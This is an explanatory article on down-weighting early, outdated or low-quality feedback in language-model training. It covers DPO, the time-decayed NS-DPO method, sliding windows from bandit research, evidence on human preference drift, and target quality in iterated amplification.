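# Discounting early or low-quality feedback when training large AI models

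## What feedback is, why it is uneven, and what discounting changes

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. They then train it on feedback, which is any signal about how good an output is, such as an answer that a person wrote for the model to imitate, a judgement that one answer is better than another, a score, or the result of an automatic check. Much of this feedback is wrong, and early feedback is often worse than later feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a typical contract with a data vendor, in which human judgements arrive in weekly batches for six weeks. The early weeks are partly for calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of those batches for poor quality.

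Discounting a piece of feedback means giving it less influence on the model than other feedback. The most extreme form is to discard a batch entirely, while milder forms keep it but count it for half or a tenth as much. Either way, the developer is betting that reducing the influence of errors will help the model more than losing useful information will hurt it.

### From feedback to a change in the model

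Training turns each piece of feedback into a loss, a number that is high when the model's current behaviour fits the feedback badly. The gradient of that loss records, for every adjustable number in the model (its parameters, often billions of them), how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training program then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is:

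new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient from example i, the learning rate sets the step size, and wᵢ is the example's weight. Ordinary training gives every example the same weight. A weight of 0.5 halves an example's contribution to the update, and a weight of 0 removes it. Under this simple rule, halving every weight has the same effect as halving the learning rate, so discounting requires unequal weights.

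The form of the loss depends on the kind of feedback. The simplest kind is a demonstration. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT, whose method OpenAI later adapted for ChatGPT, starting with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. One sample prompt is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. A demonstration for this prompt would be a story that a contractor wrote, and the loss falls as the model assigns that text a higher probability.

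Comparing two answers is easier than writing one. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one the annotator preferred. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, which scores outputs in place of people. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded choice. If A scores one point above B and the annotator records A, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator records B by mistake, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores in the wrong direction.

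The next stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more probable. In this setting, the model being trained is called the "policy", a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. A mistake the reward model learned from its training pairs can affect every answer it scores, including answers no person has looked at.

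Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy can supply the scores itself. For an answer y to a prompt x, they define an implicit reward:

r(y) = β × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The policy's probability for the answer is π(y | x), π_ref is a frozen reference copy (usually the model before this stage of training), and β governs how strongly training holds the policy near that copy. The DPO loss for one pair is then:

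loss = −log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

For the bear story, lowering this loss makes the preferred version more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference copy. DPO is still in use, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as the stage that follows training on demonstrations.

DPO's gradient already weights each pair by σ(r(rejected) − r(preferred)), which is large when the policy's ranking contradicts the recorded preference. With implicit rewards two points apart, the weight is 0.12 if the policy agrees with the recorded preference and 0.88 if it does not. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate. But the weight depends only on disagreement, so it does not distinguish a pair that the policy has yet to learn from one that the annotator labelled wrongly.

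*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each pair's loss by a number that shrinks as the pair ages. The pair's gradient is then scaled by the product of this discount and DPO's own multiplier. A mislabelled pair discounted by half can still have a combined multiplier of 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44, nearly four times that of an undiscounted, correctly labelled pair that the policy already ranks properly.

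Some tasks need no human judge. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a verification function replaces the reward model. The verifier might compare the final number in a maths answer with the known solution or, in Lambert's example, check that every sentence of a poem about a goldfish begins with the letter g. An answer that passes earns the reward.

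### Why feedback is uneven

There are separate reasons to discount a piece of feedback, including its age and its low quality. These two often go together, but a remedy for one problem can be useless against another.

The age of feedback matters by itself only if the right answer has changed. Son and colleagues list new information, changes in who is being asked, and cultural trends as causes of such change. For example, a 2022 judgement about which of two answers better reflects public opinion may have been correct when the annotator made it but wrong now, while a check from the same week that 17 × 23 = 391 is still valid.

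Recent feedback can still be poor if its source is unreliable. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes poor human judgements to gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases, none of which depends on when the feedback was given. A weak supervisor, meaning a person or model that gives feedback to a more capable model, can also be unreliable at any time, so its new labels may be worse than an expert's old ones.

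Feedback can also be correct and current but irrelevant, because it concerns outputs that the model no longer produces. Suppose an annotator rightly preferred a clumsy summary to an incoherent one, and the model now writes neither. Lambert explains that developers prefer comparisons between outputs of the model in training or its close relatives ("on-policy" data), because models differ in their writing patterns. Ouyang and colleagues could have kept collecting comparisons on their newest policy, but most of theirs came from the models they had trained on demonstrations, before reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the same mismatch builds up within a single run. Staleness measures it as the number of model updates between generating a sample and using it.

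Meta's practice shows that the age of feedback does not by itself determine whether it should be used. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained Llama 3 on feedback in six rounds, and in each round it used all the preference data collected so far for the reward model but only the latest batches for DPO. A likely explanation is that a reward model benefits from seeing good and bad answers of many kinds, while DPO acts directly on the policy and gains most from pairs that resemble what the policy now writes. If Meta had instead thought the early labels were wrong, it would have had reason to drop them from the reward model's data too.

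Later feedback is not always better. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The annotators became more familiar with the work and more efficient, but the model also improved, so they increasingly had to choose between two good answers. The share of pairs they marked as nearly equal or unsure rose sharply, while the share with a clear winner fell. An experienced annotator comparing two similarly good answers may give a less reliable label than a novice comparing a good answer with a bad one. For Llama 3, Meta addressed this by discarding pairs with similar responses, whichever batch they came from.

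### Random and systematic error

The error rate, written ε, is the probability that a piece of feedback is wrong. It doesn't measure whether the errors follow a pattern, which matters at least as much.

A random error does not depend on the question or the output being judged. An annotator who clicks the wrong button on one pair in five, whatever the pair, has a random error rate of 0.2. Of every 100 judgements, about 80 push the model the right way and 20 the wrong way, which leaves a net push of 60 the right way. The signal is weaker than it would be without errors, but more data of the same quality will make it clearer.

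A systematic error recurs on the same kind of question or output. If annotators choose the longer answer whenever they cannot tell which is correct, their mistakes all favour length and do not cancel out. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* notes that reward models often place too much weight on length and on agreement with the user, and too little on factual correctness. Lambert adds prefix bias, where the opening of an answer influences the judgement too much, and warns that such biases pass easily into the final model. More data makes this worse in one respect, because the model learns the wrong rule more precisely. An annotator who is wrong on 5% of pairs, always by preferring a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, may do more damage than one who is wrong at random on 20%.

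### What discounting costs

Every piece of feedback with a reduced weight also contributes less information. Effective sample size puts a number on the loss. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision as the weighted set:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If the individual measurements are independent and equally noisy, that variance is proportional to the sum of the squared weights divided by the square of the sum of the weights. For n equal weights this ratio is 1/n, so its inverse is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same variance.

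Suppose one answer has ten ratings, five old and five new, and the old ones get a weight of 0.5. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, or 7.5² / (5 + 1.25) = 9. Halving the weight of half the data therefore loses the equivalent of one rating. At a weight of 0.1 the effective sample size falls to about 6, and at 0 it falls to 5. Mild discounting reduces it only slightly, and most of the reduction comes with severe discounting.

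Whether the price is worth paying depends on how wrong the old ratings are. Suppose that individual ratings scatter around their average with a variance of 1, that the new ratings are right on average, and that the old ones are too high by a fixed amount. The expected squared error of the weighted average is then its variance plus the square of the bias that remains:

| Old ratings too high by | Old ratings at full weight | At half weight | Dropped |
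|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

If the old ratings are unbiased, dropping them doubles the error. If they are moderately biased, giving them half weight works better than either dropping them or counting them fully. Dropping them is best only in the last row. Discounting reduces the error only if the new ratings don't share the bias. If all ten ratings are too high by 1, the average will be too high by 1 whatever the weights, and discounting the old ones just adds noise. Training a language model is far more complicated than averaging ten numbers, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how much accuracy discounting loses.

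### Two meanings of "stable"

Claims that discounting "stabilises" training can mean either that the run does not collapse (suffer a sudden and lasting fall in performance) or that the final model is good. Lambert's test for a broken set-up is to watch evaluations whose scores this kind of training normally barely changes, such as the knowledge test MMLU. A drop of 10 to 20 points suggests a fault in the method rather than mediocre data.

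A run can pass that test and still produce a worse model. If the reward model overrates length, the reward may climb smoothly to the end while the answers grow longer but no more accurate. Even without such a fault, whether a model is good depends on how it is measured. Lambert quotes the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, who observed in 2023 that DPO improved their results with human judges but lowered their benchmark scores. Discounting may prevent a collapse without improving what the model learns. It may also improve the final model in a run that would not have collapsed, so an experiment that measures only one of these outcomes doesn't show whether the other occurred.

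### Ideas with similar names

Reinforcement learning has its own discount factor, usually written γ. It multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, so that an agent values a reward now more than the same reward later. This discount depends on when the reward arrives within a task, not on the age or quality of the feedback behind it. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually sets γ = 1, since one score covers the whole answer. A paper may therefore report "no discounting" in this sense and still give old or doubtful labels less weight.

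Learning-rate decay shrinks the update steps as training proceeds. It affects every example in an update equally, and depends on when an example enters the run, not when it was collected. It doesn't simply favour late data, because the steps are smallest at the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) tested finished models on their own training batches in the original order. When the learning rate had fallen steadily to zero, the fit was best on batches slightly before the end, so the end may be a poor place for the best data. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) retrained models with the same high-quality data in different tenths of the run, and got the best result by placing it where the loss in this kind of test was lowest. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding extra curated data over the final tenth of training gave the best score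 when the learning rate was held constant until that point. Under a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually, the same change left the score slightly below that of the plain run. A possible reason, given in the report, is that the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt.

Some methods apply decay within a single answer. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) modify DPO by multiplying the contribution of the token at position t by γᵗ, with γ below 1, so that earlier tokens count for more. They report gains over ordinary DPO of 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality. Son and colleagues also modify DPO with powers of γ, but their exponent is the number of time steps since the annotator made the judgement. The method of Shao and colleagues does not take the age of a judgement into account.

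## Reducing the weight of feedback as it ages

When every preference pair has a date, a developer can discount old pairs without judging individual labels. Son and colleagues do this in Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO) with one extra hyperparameter, the decay factor γ. They assume that people's preferences drift and that the trained model should match current preferences.

### From a date to a weight

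Each record in an NS-DPO dataset contains a prompt, a preferred answer, a rejected answer and the time step t at which the annotator chose between them. A step could be a day, a week or a delivery from a vendor. The present is step T, so the newest labels come from step T − 1.

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one fixed score. Son and colleagues use a version in which the score can change:

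probability of preferring A to B at time t = σ(score of A at t − score of B at t)

If A's score is one point above B's in January and one point below it in June, an annotator picks A with probability 0.73 in January and 0.27 in June. Without the dates, the January and June labels look contradictory, even though the annotators made no mistake.

Learning a separate set of scores for every step would take far more data than most developers have. NS-DPO estimates only the present scores and treats an old label as weaker evidence about them:

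loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

Here r is the implicit reward from DPO and the sum runs over all pairs. A pair from the newest step has a weight of 1, and the weight is multiplied by γ for each step further back. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. The decay changes the size of a pair's contribution to the gradient but not its direction, so an outdated label still pushes the model towards the answer its annotator preferred.

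At γ = 0.95, the value in two of the three sets of language-model experiments, a label's weight halves about every 13.5 steps. A label 50 steps older than the newest keeps 0.95⁵⁰ of its weight, or about 8%. For 100 steps with equal numbers of labels, the weights sum to 19.9 and their squares to 10.3, which gives an effective sample size of about 38 steps' worth of data. If nothing has drifted, the developer has given up the equivalent of more than 60 steps of labels for no benefit. Small changes in γ make a large difference:

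| γ | Weight at 10 steps old | Weight at 50 steps old | Effective sample size, out of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | almost 0 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% | 19 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 38 |
| 0.97 | 74% | 22% | 60 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 92 |

Decay also shrinks the overall gradient. The average weight at γ = 0.95 is about 0.2, so under the simple update rule the run behaves partly as if its learning rate were a fifth as large. Son and colleagues rescaled the gradients in their synthetic experiments to remove this difference. Without such a correction, an experimenter could mistake the effect of slower training for an effect of discounting.

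### Decay and sliding windows

A sliding window keeps the most recent labels at full weight and drops the rest. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes it as a 100% discount on everything past a set age.

A window of 38 steps has the same effective sample size as decay with γ = 0.95, but the two handle a sudden change in preferences differently. If the change happened 50 steps ago, the window contains no outdated labels, while decay still gives them 7% of the total weight. If it happened 20 steps ago, outdated labels make up 47% of the window and 35% of the total weight under decay. A window is therefore better for a developer who knows roughly when the change happened, while decay is safer for one who doesn't, because it has already reduced the weights of the outdated labels closest to the change.

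Both techniques come from research on bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines ("arms") with unknown average payouts and can play only one per round. Regret is the expected difference between what the best choices would have earned and what the gambler earned. A common family of rules for choosing arms, called upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each arm by its average payout so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and the gambler plays the arm with the highest score. The bonus shrinks as evidence about an arm accumulates.

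In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) analysed two UCB rules for payouts that change over time. Discounted UCB, which they credit to Kocsis and Szepesvári, multiplies each past reward by a power of γ. Their own sliding-window UCB averages rewards from only the last τ rounds. Once τ rounds have passed since a change, the windowed average has no bias, but the discounted average still has a small bias that they have to bound separately in their proof.

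In one of their simulations, arm 1 gave a reward 50% of the time and arm 3 gave one 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when arm 3's rate was 90%. Plain UCB, which weights all rewards equally, switched to arm 3 quickly but took very long to return to arm 1 after round 5,000, because its average for arm 3 still included the many rewards from those rounds. Discounted UCB (with γ = 0.9975) and sliding-window UCB (with a window of about 1,200 rounds) both adapted fast and performed almost equally well. They were nearly equal again in a second simulation, where one arm's expected reward rose and fell smoothly.

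Forgetting old feedback adds a moderate loss when payouts stay fixed, but it can avoid a much larger one when they change. In a problem with fixed payouts, a good rule's regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. Garivier and Moulines proved that any rule this efficient must have regret of at least the order of T/log T in some problem with sudden changes. With a well-chosen γ or τ, and a fixed number of changes, the forgetting rules keep regret near the order of √T. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, log T is about 9, T/log T is about 1,100 and √T is 100.

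When the evidence about an arm ages, its uncertainty bonus grows and the rule tries the arm again. Preference training with NS-DPO differs in this respect because it uses a fixed dataset and cannot collect new judgements. Discounting therefore leaves it with less evidence and no way to replace what was lost.

### How fast the weights should fall

A quick decay leaves few labels to learn from, and a slow one leaves many outdated labels in the estimate. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) expresses this trade-off with a memory horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps at γ = 0.95. For a predictor with d adjustable parameters over T rounds, the main part of its bound on the extra loss is proportional to:

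dT/h + hP

P is the total distance that the best parameters move as the world changes. A longer memory reduces the first term, because more data go into the estimate, but increases the second, because more of those data are out of date. The sum is smallest when h = √(dT/P), which corresponds to γ = 1 − √(P/(dT)).

Son and colleagues choose γ by a formula of the same form:

γ = 1 − (B/(dT))^(1/2)

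B is the variation budget, an upper limit on the total distance that the best parameters move between the first step and the present. In the synthetic experiment, the true preference consists of eight numbers that start as (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and rotate to (0, 1, 0, 1, …), a path of length about 3.1. With d = 8 and T = 101, the formula gives γ ≈ 0.94. A model with 4,000 parameters and the same amount of drift would need γ ≈ 0.997, which barely discounts old labels. The formula keeps old labels for longer in larger models because more parameters require more data.

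The exponent depends on the setting. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) tunes discounted UCB with 1 − γ proportional to (V/T)^(2/3), where V is the variation budget for the payouts. According to *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025), no window length gives sliding-window UCB the best possible growth of regret with T, even if the payouts change at most once. Short windows repeatedly discard useful observations, and long ones retain misleading observations from before the change.

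For NS-DPO, regret is the expected reward of the best policy under present preferences minus that of the trained policy. Son and colleagues bound it by splitting the error in the estimated parameters into two parts. The learning error comes from having a finite number of noisy labels, and shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of pairs. The tracking error comes from labels that reflect older preferences. Its bound is proportional to:

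B / (T(1 − γ)^(3/2)) × √(d/n)

This grows as γ approaches 1. A factor of √(T(1 − γ)) multiplies both parts and grows as γ falls, because heavy discounting leaves little evidence about some kinds of prompt and answer. With γ set by the formula, the regret is at most on the order of d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms.

Standard methods for unchanging preferences have a regret bound that shrinks as n^(−1/2), while NS-DPO's shrinks as n^(−1/4). Halving the bound therefore takes four times as much data with the standard methods and sixteen times as much with NS-DPO. NS-DPO's rate is slower because its memory horizon grows only as √n under the formula. Only about √n pairs count at close to full weight, and the error of an average over √n measurements shrinks as n^(−1/4). *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) and *Nonstationary Generalized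 Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) both give total regret of order T^(3/4) for discounted learning under drift. Averaged over T rounds, this is T^(−1/4) per round, the same rate as NS-DPO's.

The guarantee depends on conditions that a feedback dataset may not meet. The policy must be log-linear, meaning that its preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer. The developer must know B in advance. The reference policy must produce varied enough answers to reveal how people weigh every feature, and each time step must have a minimum number of pairs. A project that collects feedback for six weeks, stops for a year and then resumes would violate the last condition.

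Knowing the drift budget is also not enough by itself. If preferences change completely after the last label but before anyone uses the model, the dataset is identical to one in which nothing changed, so no choice of weights can recover the new preferences. Son and colleagues state their theorem for any pattern of drift within the budget. But when their proof bounds the tracking error, it appears to average over the times at which drift occurs, which is valid only if the drift is spread fairly evenly. The n^(−1/4) rate should not reassure a developer who fears a sudden recent change.

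### What NS-DPO achieved in simulated drift

The synthetic experiment used 20 pairs per step for 100 steps, with the preference rotating between steps 34 and 66. Ordinary DPO performed worst when Son and colleagues tested the policies on preferences at step 101. NS-DPO kept its accuracy above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, and behaved more like DPO as γ rose further. Even at γ = 0.5, the effective sample size is three steps, or 60 pairs, which may be enough to estimate eight numbers. A language model has far more to learn, so low values of γ may not work as well for one.

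A sliding-window version of DPO reached a final accuracy similar to NS-DPO's with a window of 33 steps, which covers almost exactly the period after the drift ended. A 10-step window reached about the same accuracy but trained more slowly, and windows longer than 33 steps did worse because they included conflicting labels. NS-DPO reached the same accuracy in fewer training steps than the best window, which Son and colleagues attribute to the information that remains in older pairs.

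For the language-model experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model. They measured reward accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the policy's implicit reward ranks the two answers in the same order as the label. Random guessing would score 50%.

The first dataset had 10,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers, spread at random over 100 steps. One reward model, PairRM, supplied the labels before a change point, and another, ArmoRM, supplied them afterwards and in the test. The change came at step 51, 66 or 81. Son and colleagues also varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. The share of total weight on PairRM's labels follows from the dates alone:

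| ArmoRM takes over at step | PairRM's share under DPO | PairRM's share under NS-DPO, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 7% |
| 66 | 65% | 16% |
| 81 | 80% | 35% |

When the reward models disagree on every pair and the change comes at step 81, four-fifths of the labels train DPO toward the opposite of the preferences it is tested on. NS-DPO gives the new labels most of the weight at all three change points. Consistent with this, NS-DPO stayed above 50% throughout, while DPO failed to learn the new preferences when disagreement was high. The gap was wider when the change came later, and the largest gaps across this dataset and the next were about 20 percentage points. The two methods performed about equally well when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer.

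The second dataset contained 15,000 training pairs on potentially harmful requests, with labels that switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. NS-DPO again did better than DPO, especially after late changes, but here Son and colleagues set γ from the known change point:

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − change point)

This gives 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. In both cases, every label from before the change keeps less than 1% of its weight. The experiment therefore shows how well decay works when the developer already knows the date of the change, which may not be the case with real feedback. When the shift from helpfulness to safety was gradual, NS-DPO led by over 10 points, though the size of the lead depended on γ.

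The third dataset used survey questions on global issues. Its labels followed answers from the United States for 33 steps, then shifted gradually to those from Germany, Japan or Brazil and stayed there. Son and colleagues kept only responses whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries, which guaranteed a sizeable drift. NS-DPO scored above 60%, while DPO and IPO, a related method, each scored around 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could in principle learn the trend, hardly improved on DPO.

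On UltraFeedback data with no drift, NS-DPO matched DPO. This only partly supports Son and colleagues' conclusion that their method does no harm when drift is negligible. With only 500 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so the test could easily miss a small loss. At γ = 0.95, the 10,000 training pairs are equivalent to about 3,850 equally weighted ones, and the result suggests that 3,850 were enough for this task. Discounting would be more likely to hurt a developer who has only a few hundred pairs.

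These experiments do not show whether decay prevents a training run from collapsing. They also do not show whether the model writes better answers, since reward accuracy measures how the model ranks existing answers.

### Outdated labels and careless labels

In all these simulations, the old labels consistently reflect a different preference. Poor early feedback often has other causes, such as random errors by new annotators who misread the instructions or click too fast.

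Such errors justify a lower weight, but a much milder reduction than exponential decay produces. For independent votes on a question with one right answer, the best rule weights each vote by log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the voter's error rate. If early annotators are wrong 20% of the time and later ones 5%, the weights are 1.39 and 2.94, so an early vote should count for nearly half as much as a later one. At γ = 0.95, a label's weight falls to that level after about 15 steps and to 8% after 50. Voting is only a rough model of training, but it shows the problem with decay, which keeps lowering a label's weight even though the label's error rate hasn't changed. If annotators need two weeks to learn the job and are steady afterwards, a lower weight on the first two weeks of labels fits better than a penalty that grows every week.

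The simulations are more relevant when early errors are systematic and later feedback corrects them. For example, the first annotators might have favoured long answers until the developer rewrote the guidelines. Their labels would then conflict with later ones, much as PairRM's labels conflict with ArmoRM's. Decay should help in this case, as would using only labels collected since the guidelines changed.

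### Dated judgements from real people

The best direct evidence on whether human answers drift comes from *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that recurred twice in every session, and 404 people completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

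Much of this instability doesn't look like steady drift. The comparisons also recurred within a session, so some reversals may have been unrelated to the passage of days. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found that agreement between a person's models declined as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. An age-based weight would have captured at most a small part of the variation.

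The age of feedback mattered more for some people than for others. A preference model adapted from DPO had an error rate 16 points higher for participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for those whose answers and fitted models were both stable. In the unstable group, the model's errors also rose with the number of comparisons since training, in three of the four sessions that Keswani and colleagues used for training. Recent labels were more useful for these participants, as NS-DPO assumes.

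Other participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been tired, or that their preferences may have become clearer with practice. If they were tired, the early labels are better, and decay would give more weight to the worse ones. It is impossible to tell from the choices alone which explanation is right. Keswani and colleagues conclude that age-based weights suit real changes of mind, while random inconsistency calls for methods that tolerate noisy labels. They did not test either remedy on their data.

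Evidence from a much larger set of judgements suggests that comparisons stay accurate longer than ratings. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024 and cover only models whose versions did not change. During 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat, but users' standards rose. A typical model from the end of the period should have scored about 78% against its 2023 counterpart, yet users judged both answers bad about as often as they had at the start. An old record that answer A beat answer B may therefore still be accurate even if an old record that answer A was good no longer is. DPO uses only comparisons, so this evidence weakens the case for discounting year-old pairs about general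 chat. The aggregate could still hide drift on particular subjects, such as political opinion.

Early feedback can also mislead because the person giving it has not yet seen the consequences of the answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgements made at the moment of interaction may be incomplete, and that developers should collect further judgements over time. Someone who approves a travel plan on reading it may think less of it after missing a connection. The relevant age here is the time between the answer and the judgement, but the weight γ^(T − t − 1) depends only on the judgement's calendar date.

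### Choosing γ when the drift is unknown

Developers don't know the variation budget, so several researchers have looked for ways to adapt the rate of forgetting. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* combines predictors with different horizons instead of committing to one. *PEARL* (2026) links forgetting to prediction error. In one of its tests, the preferences of 75% of simulated users shifted over the first three rounds of training and then stayed fixed. Every method got much worse during the shift. By the tenth round, PEARL led a greedy baseline by 3.6 points, averaged over 20 runs, which the paper attributes to exploration while preferences were changing. Developers training on a fixed archive of preference pairs can't explore in this way.

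Prediction error is also ambiguous, because it rises both when people change their minds and when a new batch of labels was made carelessly. A rule that discounts old feedback faster whenever the error rises would give those careless labels more influence.

A simpler approach is to hold back the newest labels, train on the older ones with several values of γ, and keep the value whose model best predicts the held-back labels. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for selecting training data, which treats recency as one of the design choices and validates them on later data. Choosing γ this way takes one training run per candidate value and assumes that the newest labels are good. If the last batch came from tired annotators, the procedure would pick whichever γ best reproduces their mistakes. Testing on a small set of carefully checked recent comparisons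 would be safer.

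## Discarding old targets when the supervisor improves

Some training schemes build the supervisor partly out of the model being trained. The supervisor starts with an untrained model inside it and improves as that model does, so the developer knows that early feedback is worse than late feedback. There is little direct evidence that dropping old targets (the answers that training pushes the model towards) helps, although the supervisor's improvement seems like a good reason to do it. In some projects that dropped too much, the model lost skills.

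### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks too hard for a person to do or judge alone, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A human expert splits the question into subquestions, for example about cost and capacity. Copies of the model answer these, and the expert combines the subanswers into a final answer, which the model then learns to give directly. As the model improves, its subanswers improve, and so do the final answers used as its training targets. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate the expert and takes over producing the targets.

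At first, the model answers at random, so the expert often receives incoherent or useless subanswers. But the expert can answer the easiest questions without help, and the model learns to copy those answers. The expert can then use the model's subanswers to answer questions that are one step harder.

One of the test tasks shows why early targets are worse. The task is to find where one of 64 items ends up after the same permutation is applied k times. To find an item's place after 32 applications, the expert asks the model for its place after 16, then asks where an item starting from there would be after 16 more. If the model answers 16-step questions correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the 32-step target is correct about 36% of the time. When the model's accuracy reaches 99%, the target is correct about 98% of the time. The expert can answer two-step questions without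 the model, so their targets are good almost from the beginning. A target's age is therefore a poor guide to its quality unless the difficulty of the question is also known.

Christiano and colleagues trained on each question–answer pair about ten times and then removed it. This is a form of sliding window that limits the number of uses instead of setting a cut-off date. They mention the removal only in a footnote about computation, where they explain that generating a pair takes about as much computation as all the training on it. They do not claim that removal protected the model from bad early answers.

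The other four tasks were evaluating a variable defined by a chain of assignments, summing a function over all inputs that match a wildcard pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding the root of a tree. A hand-written program served as the expert. Christiano and colleagues also trained models directly on the correct answers. Models trained with amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than these, although each question took about twice as much computation. Amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of the expert's decisions per task, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

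Bad early targets therefore did not prevent the model from learning. But no comparison run kept the old pairs, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of removing them. The order of the questions may also have helped. Training began with problems of size 8 and moved towards size 64, with the size increasing each time the model could predict at least 85% of its current targets. The model would therefore have seen few hard questions while its subanswers were still useless. The models that learned from correct answers followed a similar progression.

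### Averaging the model that makes the targets

A model that helps to make its own targets can amplify its own mistakes. One bad update leads to bad subanswers, which become bad targets for the next update. Christiano and colleagues reduced this risk by taking subanswers from an average of the model's parameters over about 1,000 batches, instead of from the latest version. A common way to compute such an average is:

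new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current parameters

With this rule, a single bad update immediately moves the averaged parameters by only a thousandth of its size, but the targets also lag behind the model's latest improvements. So although the method discards old pairs, it deliberately relies on slightly old versions of the model. Christiano and colleagues compare the average to the "target network" in Q-learning (a form of reinforcement learning), which is a slowly changing copy of the learner that supplies part of each target. They report that early experiments suggested averaging improved stability without materially slowing learning, but they give no figures.

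*TPMM-DPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to repeated rounds of DPO. After each round, it merges the current policy with earlier ones, using learned weights, and the merged model becomes the reference model for the next round. Earlier rounds therefore still influence training through the reference model's parameters, even though each round uses newly generated preference pairs.

### How much old feedback is worth keeping

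If a supervisor gives 1,000 labels in each of ten rounds and its accuracy rises evenly from 60% to 95%, its average accuracy is 77.5% over all ten rounds and 91% over the last three. A developer who keeps only the last three rounds has more accurate labels, but 3,000 of them instead of 10,000.

If the errors are random, the early labels are still worth keeping. For yes-or-no labels, the signal is proportional to the number of right labels minus the number of wrong ones. The noise is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of labels, if the pattern to learn is faint compared with the variation between questions.

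| Rounds kept | Average accuracy | Right minus wrong labels | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 77.5% | 5,500 | 55 |
| Last eight | 81% | 5,022 | 56 |
| Last three | 91% | 2,467 | 45 |
| Last one | 95% | 900 | 28 |

Keeping the labels from every round works better than keeping only those from the last three, even though more than a fifth of all the labels are wrong. The best cut-off drops only the first two rounds and improves on dropping nothing by about 2%.

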